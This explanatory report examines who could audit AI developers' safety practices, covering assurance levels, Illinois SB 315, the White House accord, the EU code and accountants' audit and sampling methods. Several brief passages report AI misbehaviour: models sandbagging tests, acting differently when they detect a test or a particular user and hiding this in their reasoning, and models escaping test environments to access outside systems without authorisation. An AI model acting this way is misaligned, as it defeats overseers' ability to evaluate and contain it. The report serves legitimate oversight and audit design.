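# Who could audit AI safety: accounting firms, testing laboratories, certification bodies and new auditing firms

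## What an AI safety audit is

In an AI safety audit, a qualified outside party examines an AI developer's safety practices. The auditor systematically gathers evidence and judges whether the developer's claims are true or its practices meet a given standard. Accountants, aviation authorities and food inspectors have done comparable work for decades. There is already demand for AI safety audits, but no one has settled who should carry them out. From 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

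There is no recognised profession from which a developer can hire such an auditor. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) notes that the Illinois statute requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but creates no licence, no registry and no board to admit or discipline them. Both writers co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have an interest in seeing a profession built. But technology trade groups that opposed the law also argued, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, that certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist.

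Accounting firms, testing laboratories and certification bodies all do work that resembles AI safety auditing. Whether any of them could audit AI safety depends on what the audit involves, and people in the field use "audit" for several different activities.

### Audit, evaluation, certification and accreditation

Suppose a developer says it tests every model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working code for a cyberattack or giving usable instructions for making a controlled substance.

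An evaluation measures what a model or system does. For example, an outside laboratory could run its own tests on a developer's model and report how often the model produced working attack code. The laboratory need not judge whether the result is acceptable, and it doesn't learn whether the developer ran any tests itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "verification" for checks such as going through the developer's dated records to confirm that the tests on a particular model took place before its launch. The paper is a detailed proposal for auditing the leading developers, and some of its nearly fifty authors work for organisations that already test AI models.

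An audit can draw on both activities. The auditor takes the developer's claim, decides what would count as evidence for or against it, examines test results and release records, interviews staff and reaches a conclusion. The benchmarks for that conclusion are called criteria, and they can be hard to write. In this example, they must specify whether "every model" covers a version that the developer adapted for one customer, and whether "release" includes giving a model to the developer's own engineers. Accountants settle such points before they start. In their form of audit, the assurance engagement, a practitioner measures a subject against stated criteria and gives third parties an opinion. That opinion provides either "limited" assurance or "reasonable" assurance, which implies more confidence.

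Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, person or management system meets a published standard. A certification body might certify an AI developer's system for managing its tests, after checking that the company assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects mistakes. The certificate could be accurate even if the tests were too weak to find anything. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of leading AI developers.

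Companies also use their own staff to run internal audits, which can improve a product before launch. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard these audits as independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

### Models, systems and organisations

An AI safety audit can examine a model, a deployed system or a whole organisation. A model is the trained network alone. A deployed system is the product users interact with, including the model and its instructions, filters, tools and monitoring. An audit of an organisation covers everything the company builds and runs, the computing hardware behind it, and the people who decide what to release.

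Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, should focus mainly on the organisation. This is to avoid what they call abstraction error, where an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen.

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while the company also runs research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions.
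- The model stays the same but its surroundings change. The company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, and last month's finding no longer holds.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still assist with it when other software chains many of its actions into a longer task.
- The company guards its public interface well and its internal servers badly. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, can run it without any of the public safeguards.

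Aviation offers a precedent for examining the whole rather than each part separately. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to failures of integration: the manufacturer deployed updated control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

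The developer in the example could therefore produce flawless test results for its best-known model without showing that it had tested the others. An organisation-level auditor would look for the other models in the company's records of what it trained and on which machines. This is much more work than testing one model, and Brundage and colleagues concede that it is hard to do in practice.

They define frontier AI auditing as work in which outsiders, with deep and secure access to non-public information, rigorously verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's relations with AI, such as emotional dependence.

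### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The levels are meant to help readers tell apart two audits that both find a developer's testing in order, when one auditor spent three weeks with a single model and the other spent three years inside the company.

| Level | Length | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Rough cost |
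|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states about itself | Achievable; early pilots complete | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
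| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor queries several versions of one model through the developer's interface, with safety filters on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. To check the claim about testing, this auditor could run independent tests on that model and notice an obvious mismatch between the developer's policy and its paperwork, but could not confirm that the claim holds in every case. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. One of its first examples, they say, is a review by METR, an evaluation non-profit, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They also admit that some other fields would not regard work at this level as an audit.

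An auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence. The audit team repeats a sample of the developer's internal tests, reads release checklists and decision logs, and interviews staff to learn how the developer makes decisions in practice. It also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. These checks are enough to catch a developer that reports only its favourable results, and to confirm that it followed its own release procedure for a given model, but not to find a model that it has hidden.

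At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system or decision and interview any relevant employee. They also account for the company's computing power, so an undisclosed large training run shows up as a gap in the figures. This is the first level at which an auditor could say with much confidence that the developer tested every model. AAL-4 adds protection against a well-resourced company that is trying hard to cheat, through unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware itself. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms-control verification and intend it for uses such as checking a future agreement between the United States and China.

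They recommend that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced few aim to reach AAL-2 soon. As of January 2026, they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The table's dates for those two levels assume that heavy investment begins soon, and they consider the costs very uncertain. Audits at the two lower levels can expose mistakes and sloppiness but are much less likely to expose fraud. This matters for would-be auditors because financial auditors have long struggled with a public that believes a clean audit rules out fraud.

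### What researchers have called an audit

Much of the published research described as AI auditing would not meet even the basic definition of an audit. In August 2026 Davis and colleagues reported a scoping review, a systematic survey of the literature on a topic. They screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 whose audits went beyond the model to examine how the parts of an AI system work together or how the system fits its surroundings. They compared these audits with three conditions that aerospace audits have to meet: the auditor is independent and external, the process follows a standard or certification framework, and the evidence comes from tests at the same level as the fault.

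Davis and colleagues selected the 58 documents for meeting the last condition, but the documents did not meet the other two. Over half specified no auditor role, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents offered more than 28 approaches to measuring 33 qualities. One study set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

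These figures have limits, because the review's search dates from November 2024, drew mainly on academic databases and excluded the documents of two large standards organisations. About two thirds of the papers proposed a method and never applied it. The review is therefore evidence about research, and commercial practice may have been more consistent. But in September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer entails.

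### Frontier developers and ordinary business AI

Over a third of the documents in the review concerned healthcare and an eighth concerned hiring, while less than 30% concerned general-purpose and generative systems. The companies that might need an AI auditor are also mostly hospitals, banks and employers that use AI for a particular task, often with a model that somebody else built. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy AI from their proposal.

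Auditing these companies is a different job. An auditor of a hiring tool checks whether it treats applicants fairly, and can often do so by comparing its decisions across groups. The news organisation ProPublica did something similar with COMPAS, software used in the US justice system to predict reoffending, and found bias against defendants of colour. More of the criteria also come from the law. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, education and healthcare, and requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation and logs. Verma and colleagues explain that for some of these systems, including biometric ones, a notified body (an organisation designated by an EU member state) assesses compliance before sale.

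In an audit of a frontier developer, the worst harms may be ones that have never happened, much of the evidence is secret, and there are few detailed criteria to audit against. There are few frontier developers to audit, but many ordinary deployers. Auditing developers and auditing deployers also overlap. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company using a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. Davis and colleagues found that companies building on other firms' models often cannot learn enough about those models to judge the risks they inherit.

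### The case for using existing auditors

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* takes the optimistic view that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. If so, the quickest way to get them is to extend existing professions. This argument depends on five premises, and the consequences differ depending on which one fails. A lack of people would delay audits or make them scarce. Methods that miss the important facts would be worse, because audits would take place on schedule and give people false reassurance.

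An auditor needs criteria to judge a developer against. In Illinois, auditors check whether a developer follows its own published safety protocols, so the developer writes much of the criteria itself. The law firm Akerman distinguishes this duty from judging whether the developer's models are good or bad. Beyond such protocols, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for frontier systems that were detailed enough to audit against.

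A conventional auditor can establish that the right person signed a release checklist, but whether the tests on it would have revealed a dangerous capability is a technical question, and sometimes an open one. Krywko describes work by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, which found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, and newer models no longer revealed this adjustment in their visible reasoning.

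Malackowski and Malackowski expect the large accounting firms to hire the technical talent they lack, but think it will be harder to fit that expertise into a method that satisfies auditing standards. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team should include a counterpart for every role on the development team.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks developers, regulators and auditors have enough time to prepare before 2028. Whether enough people can be found by then depends on how many can already do the work and how fast others can learn it. It also depends on the level of assurance, because an AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks and needs far fewer people than an AAL-3 audit, which takes several years.

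Auditors can stay independent of the companies they audit, but it is difficult. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that the specialists who know frontier models best often have research ties to the companies that build them. Accounting firms have long-standing rules on conflicts of interest, but the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. Closer access to a company can also threaten an auditor's independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies with access comparable to that of internal risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

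## The laws and pledges that call for auditors

Before 2026, laws on frontier AI relied mainly on developers' own accounts of their safety work. Under the California and New York statutes, and parts of the EU's AI Act, developers assess risks, publish reports on their models and disclose serious incidents. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois statute of July 2026 as a move from this kind of transparency to verification by outsiders.

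Of the texts covered here, only the Illinois statute legally requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. California and Virginia have begun work on rules for auditors. The White House has collected promises from six companies. Under an EU code of practice, developers are to bring in outside evaluators unless they can't find any.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois became the third state to require transparency from frontier developers and the first to require third-party audits. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*IL SB0315*).

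The audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. A well-funded developer could therefore train a very capable model without needing an audit if it sold little. The duty also doesn't cover a bank or hospital group with far higher revenue if it only uses models that others built.

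The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the act. The central obligation is to publish a frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. LegiScan lists what a framework has to address:

- how the company assesses catastrophic risks and reduces them
- cybersecurity and internal governance
- the use of third-party evaluations
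- risks from the company's own internal use of its models

Large developers must also publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents. An accountant can check whether a company filed a report on time or whether a committee met, but the risk assessments are much harder to check. DLA Piper calls the Illinois, California and New York laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audit, and California's act shows what kind of risk legislators had in mind. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its examples include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control. An accountant would need a biologist's help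 to judge an assessment of the biological weapon risk.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement does not apply until 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers can use the year in between to build their compliance programmes and align them with the ones they run for California and New York. Prospective auditors can use it to read much of what they would audit, because all three states require developers to publish their frameworks.

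The act is less specific about who may do the audit. The auditor must be an independent third party with demonstrated competence, but, as Malackowski and Malackowski pointed out, no licence or registry shows who qualifies. In practice the developer decides whether an auditor is competent, and the state can disagree only afterwards. State guidance could make the requirement clearer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in charge of administering it, and according to LegiScan, the agency will issue guidance in consultation with the Attorney General. The agency has no history of supervising auditors, so it would probably need outside help to define competence in AI safety.

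A developer's first violation can bring a civil penalty as high as $1 million, and the maximum rises to $3 million for each one after that. Latham & Watkins adds that only the Attorney General can enforce the act and that members of the public who are harmed cannot sue under it. The penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it roughly equals the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give for an AAL-2 audit. A developer that looked only at the fine would have little reason to pay for a thorough audit rather than a cheap one.

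Publicity may matter more than the fine. The act sets requirements for publishing and retaining audit results, so customers, journalists and rival auditors will be able to compare different companies' audits. How much they can learn depends on what the developer may leave out, and the act exempts some information from the state's freedom-of-information law. The act also protects employees who report violations in good faith, so an employee who knows that a developer misled its auditor has some legal protection for saying so.

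### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

California's two new measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the supply of auditors, and neither requires a developer to hire one. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on both, reports that legislators enacted them in 2026 and intended them to work together.

SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of interested parties to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), state bills' term for private bodies that check developers' safety practices. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting an AI audit.

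The registry could cover many more auditors than those who audit frontier developers. The prohibition, as the Transparency Coalition describes it, applies to AI audits in general, which would include a two-person consultancy that checks hiring software for bias. Its effect will depend heavily on how "audit" is defined. Most of today's testing organisations would have to register under a broad definition, but a company could avoid registration under a narrow one by calling its product an assessment.

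A registry also differs from a licence. It lets the state see who is in the market and exclude someone, but registration need not involve an examination or a minimum period of experience. California's requirements for auditors' competence will come mostly from the standards under SB 813, which the working groups have yet to write. The groups have little to build on. The Transparency Coalition names the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, as the only generally recognised framework of its kind. The framework is voluntary and is meant to help organisations build trustworthy systems, but state legislators are using it as a baseline for binding rules.

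Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs by either an existing agency or a new one, and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes to plan, and thinks the technology industry around Washington could help new auditing firms grow in Virginia. Even if that bill passes, an agency would have only months to write rules, examine applicants and issue licences before the Illinois audits begin, so the first auditors will probably start work without a Virginia licence.

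The state laws may affect one another. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord have their headquarters in California or grew mostly there, so a firm that audits one of them for Illinois may have to register in California first. If so, California's standards would fill in what Illinois's law leaves vague.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies publicly called for outside organisations to work inside their companies as evaluators. On 18 September more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders welcomed the idea and set conditions for it in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted each evaluator to keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. They said the companies it evaluates should not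 own or govern it, have other significant commercial business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. They also wanted each company to bring in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and to let them report where they disagree.

Eleven days later, on 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Microsoft is not on the list, although the open letter cited its chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who had called for embedded evaluators.

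The accord sets out four layers of controls and audits, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. First, each company builds internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, the company partners with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

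Two phrases in the third layer give companies wide discretion. "Auditor or evaluator" would let a company keep its promise by hiring a laboratory to run tests, without anyone concluding whether the company meets a standard. "Operating as intended" means as the company intended, so an outside firm could truthfully report that a monitoring system works as intended even if the company designed it to flag very little. The Illinois statute has a similar weakness because the developer also writes its own framework, but it at least lists the subjects a framework must address.

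The last control in the first layer reflects recent events. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An external auditor would therefore have a fairly concrete first task, which is to find out whether each company can now keep a model inside its test environment. This is largely a computer security problem, and security auditors already have methods for parts of it.

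Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These could give auditors firmer criteria to audit against, though the audited companies would be writing them.

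The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The White House statement refers to SpaceX, whereas the accord referred to xAI, and it names no auditors.

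These dates are in an odd order, because an auditor hired on 31 December would arrive a month before the company must have the minimum standards that the auditor needs as criteria. The company might ask its new auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be judging its own work. Stan also points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company that signs a contract in December and receives its first report in 2028 would have met the hiring deadline.

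In the best-known criticism of the accord, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who qualifies to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, and a customer or regulator would struggle to tell them apart. She gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report, which readers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

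Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. The remedies she suggests, including minimum qualifications, independent quality review and accreditation where appropriate, would favour firms like hers. But she describes the gap accurately, because the clause on external auditors includes no test of whether they are qualified. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter, many of whom come from research rather than commercial assurance, had asked for several of the same safeguards before the accord existed. Desai also concedes that neither assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and controls, nor technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

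### The EU code and its exception for a shortage

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

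Under that chapter, a signatory has its own staff evaluate a model for each systemic risk and ensures that adequately qualified independent external evaluators do so too. The code is more specific about qualifications than any of the American texts. External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential commercial information. Their work is narrower than an audit because they measure what a model does and need not examine whether the company follows its own procedures.

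A signatory can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

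The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from holding up a release for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. But it also puts less pressure on developers to help the market for evaluators grow, since a company that offers poor terms or short notice may find no takers and still follow the code. Much depends on how closely the Commission's AI Office examines companies' searches for evaluators. The AI Act gives the Commission some leverage by allowing it to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the fine is for breaching the act, and a company may try to show that it complies with the act without following the code.

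### Three candidates for the same audit

Suppose a California-based developer with annual revenue well above $500 million needs an audit in 2028. It has offers from a Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC), a ten-person non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and a start-up founded the year before.

| Text | Big Four firm | Ten-person non-profit | New start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
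| White House accord | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if independent of the developer and able to show competence in AI safety | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms, but with no record as a firm |
| California AB 1405 | Only if registered | Only if registered | Only if registered |
| Virginia HB 797 | No rule yet | No rule yet | No rule yet |
| EU code (evaluation only) | Only with experience of testing models | Yes, for risks it knows well and if its security is adequate | Yes, if its staff have the experience and its security is adequate |

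None of these texts excludes a candidate because of its size, age or legal form. The accounting firm can most easily prove that it knows how to audit, but it would have the most trouble proving that it understands AI safety. The non-profit could assess the company's biological risk testing with authority, but it might never have examined a corporate governance process, and its ten people would find it hard to cover a whole framework. The start-up's chances depend largely on whether Illinois accepts its employees' past work as the firm's demonstrated competence. If Illinois doesn't, no new firm could win its first audit.

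Independence conditions could change the ranking. A Big Four firm may already audit the developer's accounts, advise it on tax or resell its software, and the AI Evaluator Forum letter would rule out any evaluator that has other significant business with the developer. It would also rule out a start-up if a developer had invested enough to own or control it. The non-profit would best meet these conditions, if frontier companies do not govern it. But the letter is not binding, and a developer could reject all its conditions and still honour the accord.

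### Whether a promise can support a new firm

The accord creates at most six customers, and they had four weeks to hire an auditor between the meeting on 3 December and the deadline. Nobody can found, staff and insure an auditing firm in that time, so the first contracts will go to organisations that already exist. A new firm would have to win clients when those contracts come up for renewal or when clients become unhappy with their first choice.

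The market would also be small. If all six companies bought one AAL-1 audit a year, at the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate, it would be worth between $1.8 million and $3.6 million. If each specialist costs a firm $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would support six to twelve people across all the competing auditors. If the companies bought AAL-2 audits instead, the market would be worth $6 million or more, enough for at least twenty people. Only the multi-year AAL-3 audits would sustain several sizeable firms, and the accord does not require any company to buy one.

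A founder would also have to explain to investors what happens if a signatory leaves the accord. No one can fine a company for leaving, and a new administration might drop the accord altogether. The Illinois law is a more reliable source of demand, because its audits recur every year and are backed by a penalty, though a small one. But it too would bring few customers, and its first audits are more than a year away. A later federal law could increase this demand or replace it with something else. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law, but Trump has resisted calls for new rules on AI safety.

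The pledge alone is therefore too weak a basis for a new company. It could still help a firm with other income, since an appointment by one of the six would be strong evidence of competence when the Illinois audits begin. Most founders would have to earn that other income from the much larger number of businesses that deploy ordinary AI systems, whose insurers and corporate customers are starting to ask for proof of safety.

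## What accounting firms can offer

The companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of December to hire an auditor, and accounting firms have the largest supply of auditors. PwC (2025) reported more than 370,000 people in 149 countries, although many of them work in tax and consulting. Accountants already give opinions on subjects other than financial statements, such as carbon emissions, data security and compliance with loan agreements, and they follow much the same steps each time. Whether those steps would work at an AI developer depends on which claim the developer wants examined.

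### The standards for an assurance engagement

When accountants outside the United States provide assurance on anything other than historical financial statements, they mostly work under a general standard called ISAE 3000. US accountants use attestation standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes these as building blocks. An accountant always applies a section of common concepts, then adds a second for the type of service and sometimes a third for the particular subject.

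None of the subject sections is about AI, but one covers compliance with laws and contracts. That section would suit the Illinois audit fairly well, because the auditor judges whether a developer has complied with an act. For other AI work, the accountant can rely on the first two blocks alone.

The type of service determines how much a reader can conclude from the report:

- An examination gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The accountant gathers enough evidence to state an opinion in positive form, for example that a claim is true in all material respects. Audits of financial statements give this level.
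- A review gives limited assurance. The accountant does less, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is materially wrong.
- In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of checks, reports the findings and gives no opinion. A developer could truthfully announce that a Big Four firm had "examined its safety records" after buying only this.

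Accountants' assurance levels describe confidence in one claim, while the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much of the company an auditor can see. An audit can therefore rank high on the first scale and low on the second. For example, an accountant could give reasonable assurance that a safety committee met every month without knowing anything about the models it discussed.

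### Testing whether every release had a safety review

Suppose a developer made 200 releases last year, including updates and versions adapted for single customers, and claims that every release went through its required safety review. An accounting firm could check that claim with methods it already uses.

Before accepting the work, the firm checks that it is independent of the developer, that usable criteria exist and that the evidence is likely to exist. If the developer kept no dated records of its releases, the firm should decline. The partner in charge also has to know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. Modest knowledge is enough here because the claim is about a procedure.

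Audit criteria should be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable, according to a joint report on AI assurance that the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart published in July 2025, as described in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. A criterion that required "an appropriate review" would fail, because two auditors could look at the same file and disagree about whether the developer had met it. "A written report on four named tests, signed by someone outside the product team before any customer received the model" would be measurable. It might still be incomplete if the four tests left out a serious risk, and the accountant would need technical advice to notice. Under the joint report, the developer can choose the criteria and whoever commissions the engagement is responsible for deciding that they are appropriate, so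 a developer that commissions its own audit does both.

The firm then considers where the claim is most likely to be false, such as in emergency fixes, versions built for one large customer, and launches the company rushed to match a competitor. It examines more of these than of routine updates.

To check that releases were reviewed, the auditor should pick releases from the logs of what the company put into use and look for the matching reviews. An auditor who starts from the file of completed reviews will see only the releases that had one. Comparing the dates in the two systems would expose a sign-off added after the release. The auditor may also need an engineer to establish that the logs are complete and that staff can't edit them, but large accounting firms already employ people who do this for financial systems.

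Finally, the firm gives its opinion. If it finds two releases without a review, the claim is false as written. The developer could correct it to "198 of our 200 releases", and the firm could then give a clean opinion on the corrected claim. If the developer refused, the firm would have to qualify its opinion or state that the claim is wrong. If the logs were unreliable, the firm would decline to give any opinion.

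The joint report suggests that such an engagement cover a fixed period, perhaps six months or a year. A fixed period suits a claim about last year's releases, since the records of a finished year should not change.

### What a clean sample can prove

Auditors often examine a sample of records, and a short calculation shows how much a clean sample is worth. Let *p* be the true share of releases that skipped the review. If the auditor picks *n* releases independently and at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

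(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent checks, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| 300 | about 1%, or 1 in 100 |
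| 3,000 | about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If all 60 records showed that the review took place, the auditor could say with some confidence that no more than about 5% of releases skipped it. One failure among the 60 would raise that bound to nearly 8%.

But the developer claimed that *every* release had a review, and 5% of 200 is ten releases. If exactly one release had skipped its review, a random sample of 60 would have only a 30% chance of including that release. The missing review might also be the one that mattered most. The auditor can avoid sampling error by checking all 200, which is tedious but possible. The remaining doubt is then whether the logs list every release. In this respect a frontier developer is easier to audit than a bank, which makes too many payments for an auditor to check them all.

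### Testing whether a model could help a weapon-maker

Now suppose the same developer claims that its model "cannot give serious help to a weapon-maker." An accounting firm would struggle to find criteria for checking this. "Serious help" has to mean more help than a good textbook gives, so somebody must define the comparison. One way is to give two groups with some training in biology the same planning task, let only one group use the model, and decide in advance how much better that group must do for the help to count as serious. Judging whether the task is a fair substitute for planning a real weapon takes expertise in biology that accountants lack.

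Sampling works much less well for this claim. To show that the model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. A specialist who spent ten minutes on each answer would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work, to grade them all. The testers could use another AI model as the grader, but they would still need the specialist to check that it recognises subtle help as well as obvious help.

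Even that result would not prove that the model cannot fail, and no number of trials could. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to attempts that resemble the tests. A person seeking a weapon learns from each refusal and looks for wording that works, whereas release records don't change in response to the auditor. Thirty thousand variations on a few questions provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent checks, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

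The result would also go out of date. The joint report warns that evidence from one point in time may lose its relevance as an AI system changes. An opinion issued in March might not hold in June if the developer had since connected the model to new tools.

### Relying on outside experts

The accountants' standards allow a firm to use experts from other fields. The firm has to check the expert's competence and objectivity, agree on what the expert will do, and understand the field well enough to judge whether the finished work is adequate. It keeps full responsibility for the opinion, even if a wrong conclusion came from the expert. According to the joint report, accountants would lead the team and bring in data scientists or AI engineers when a system is complex.

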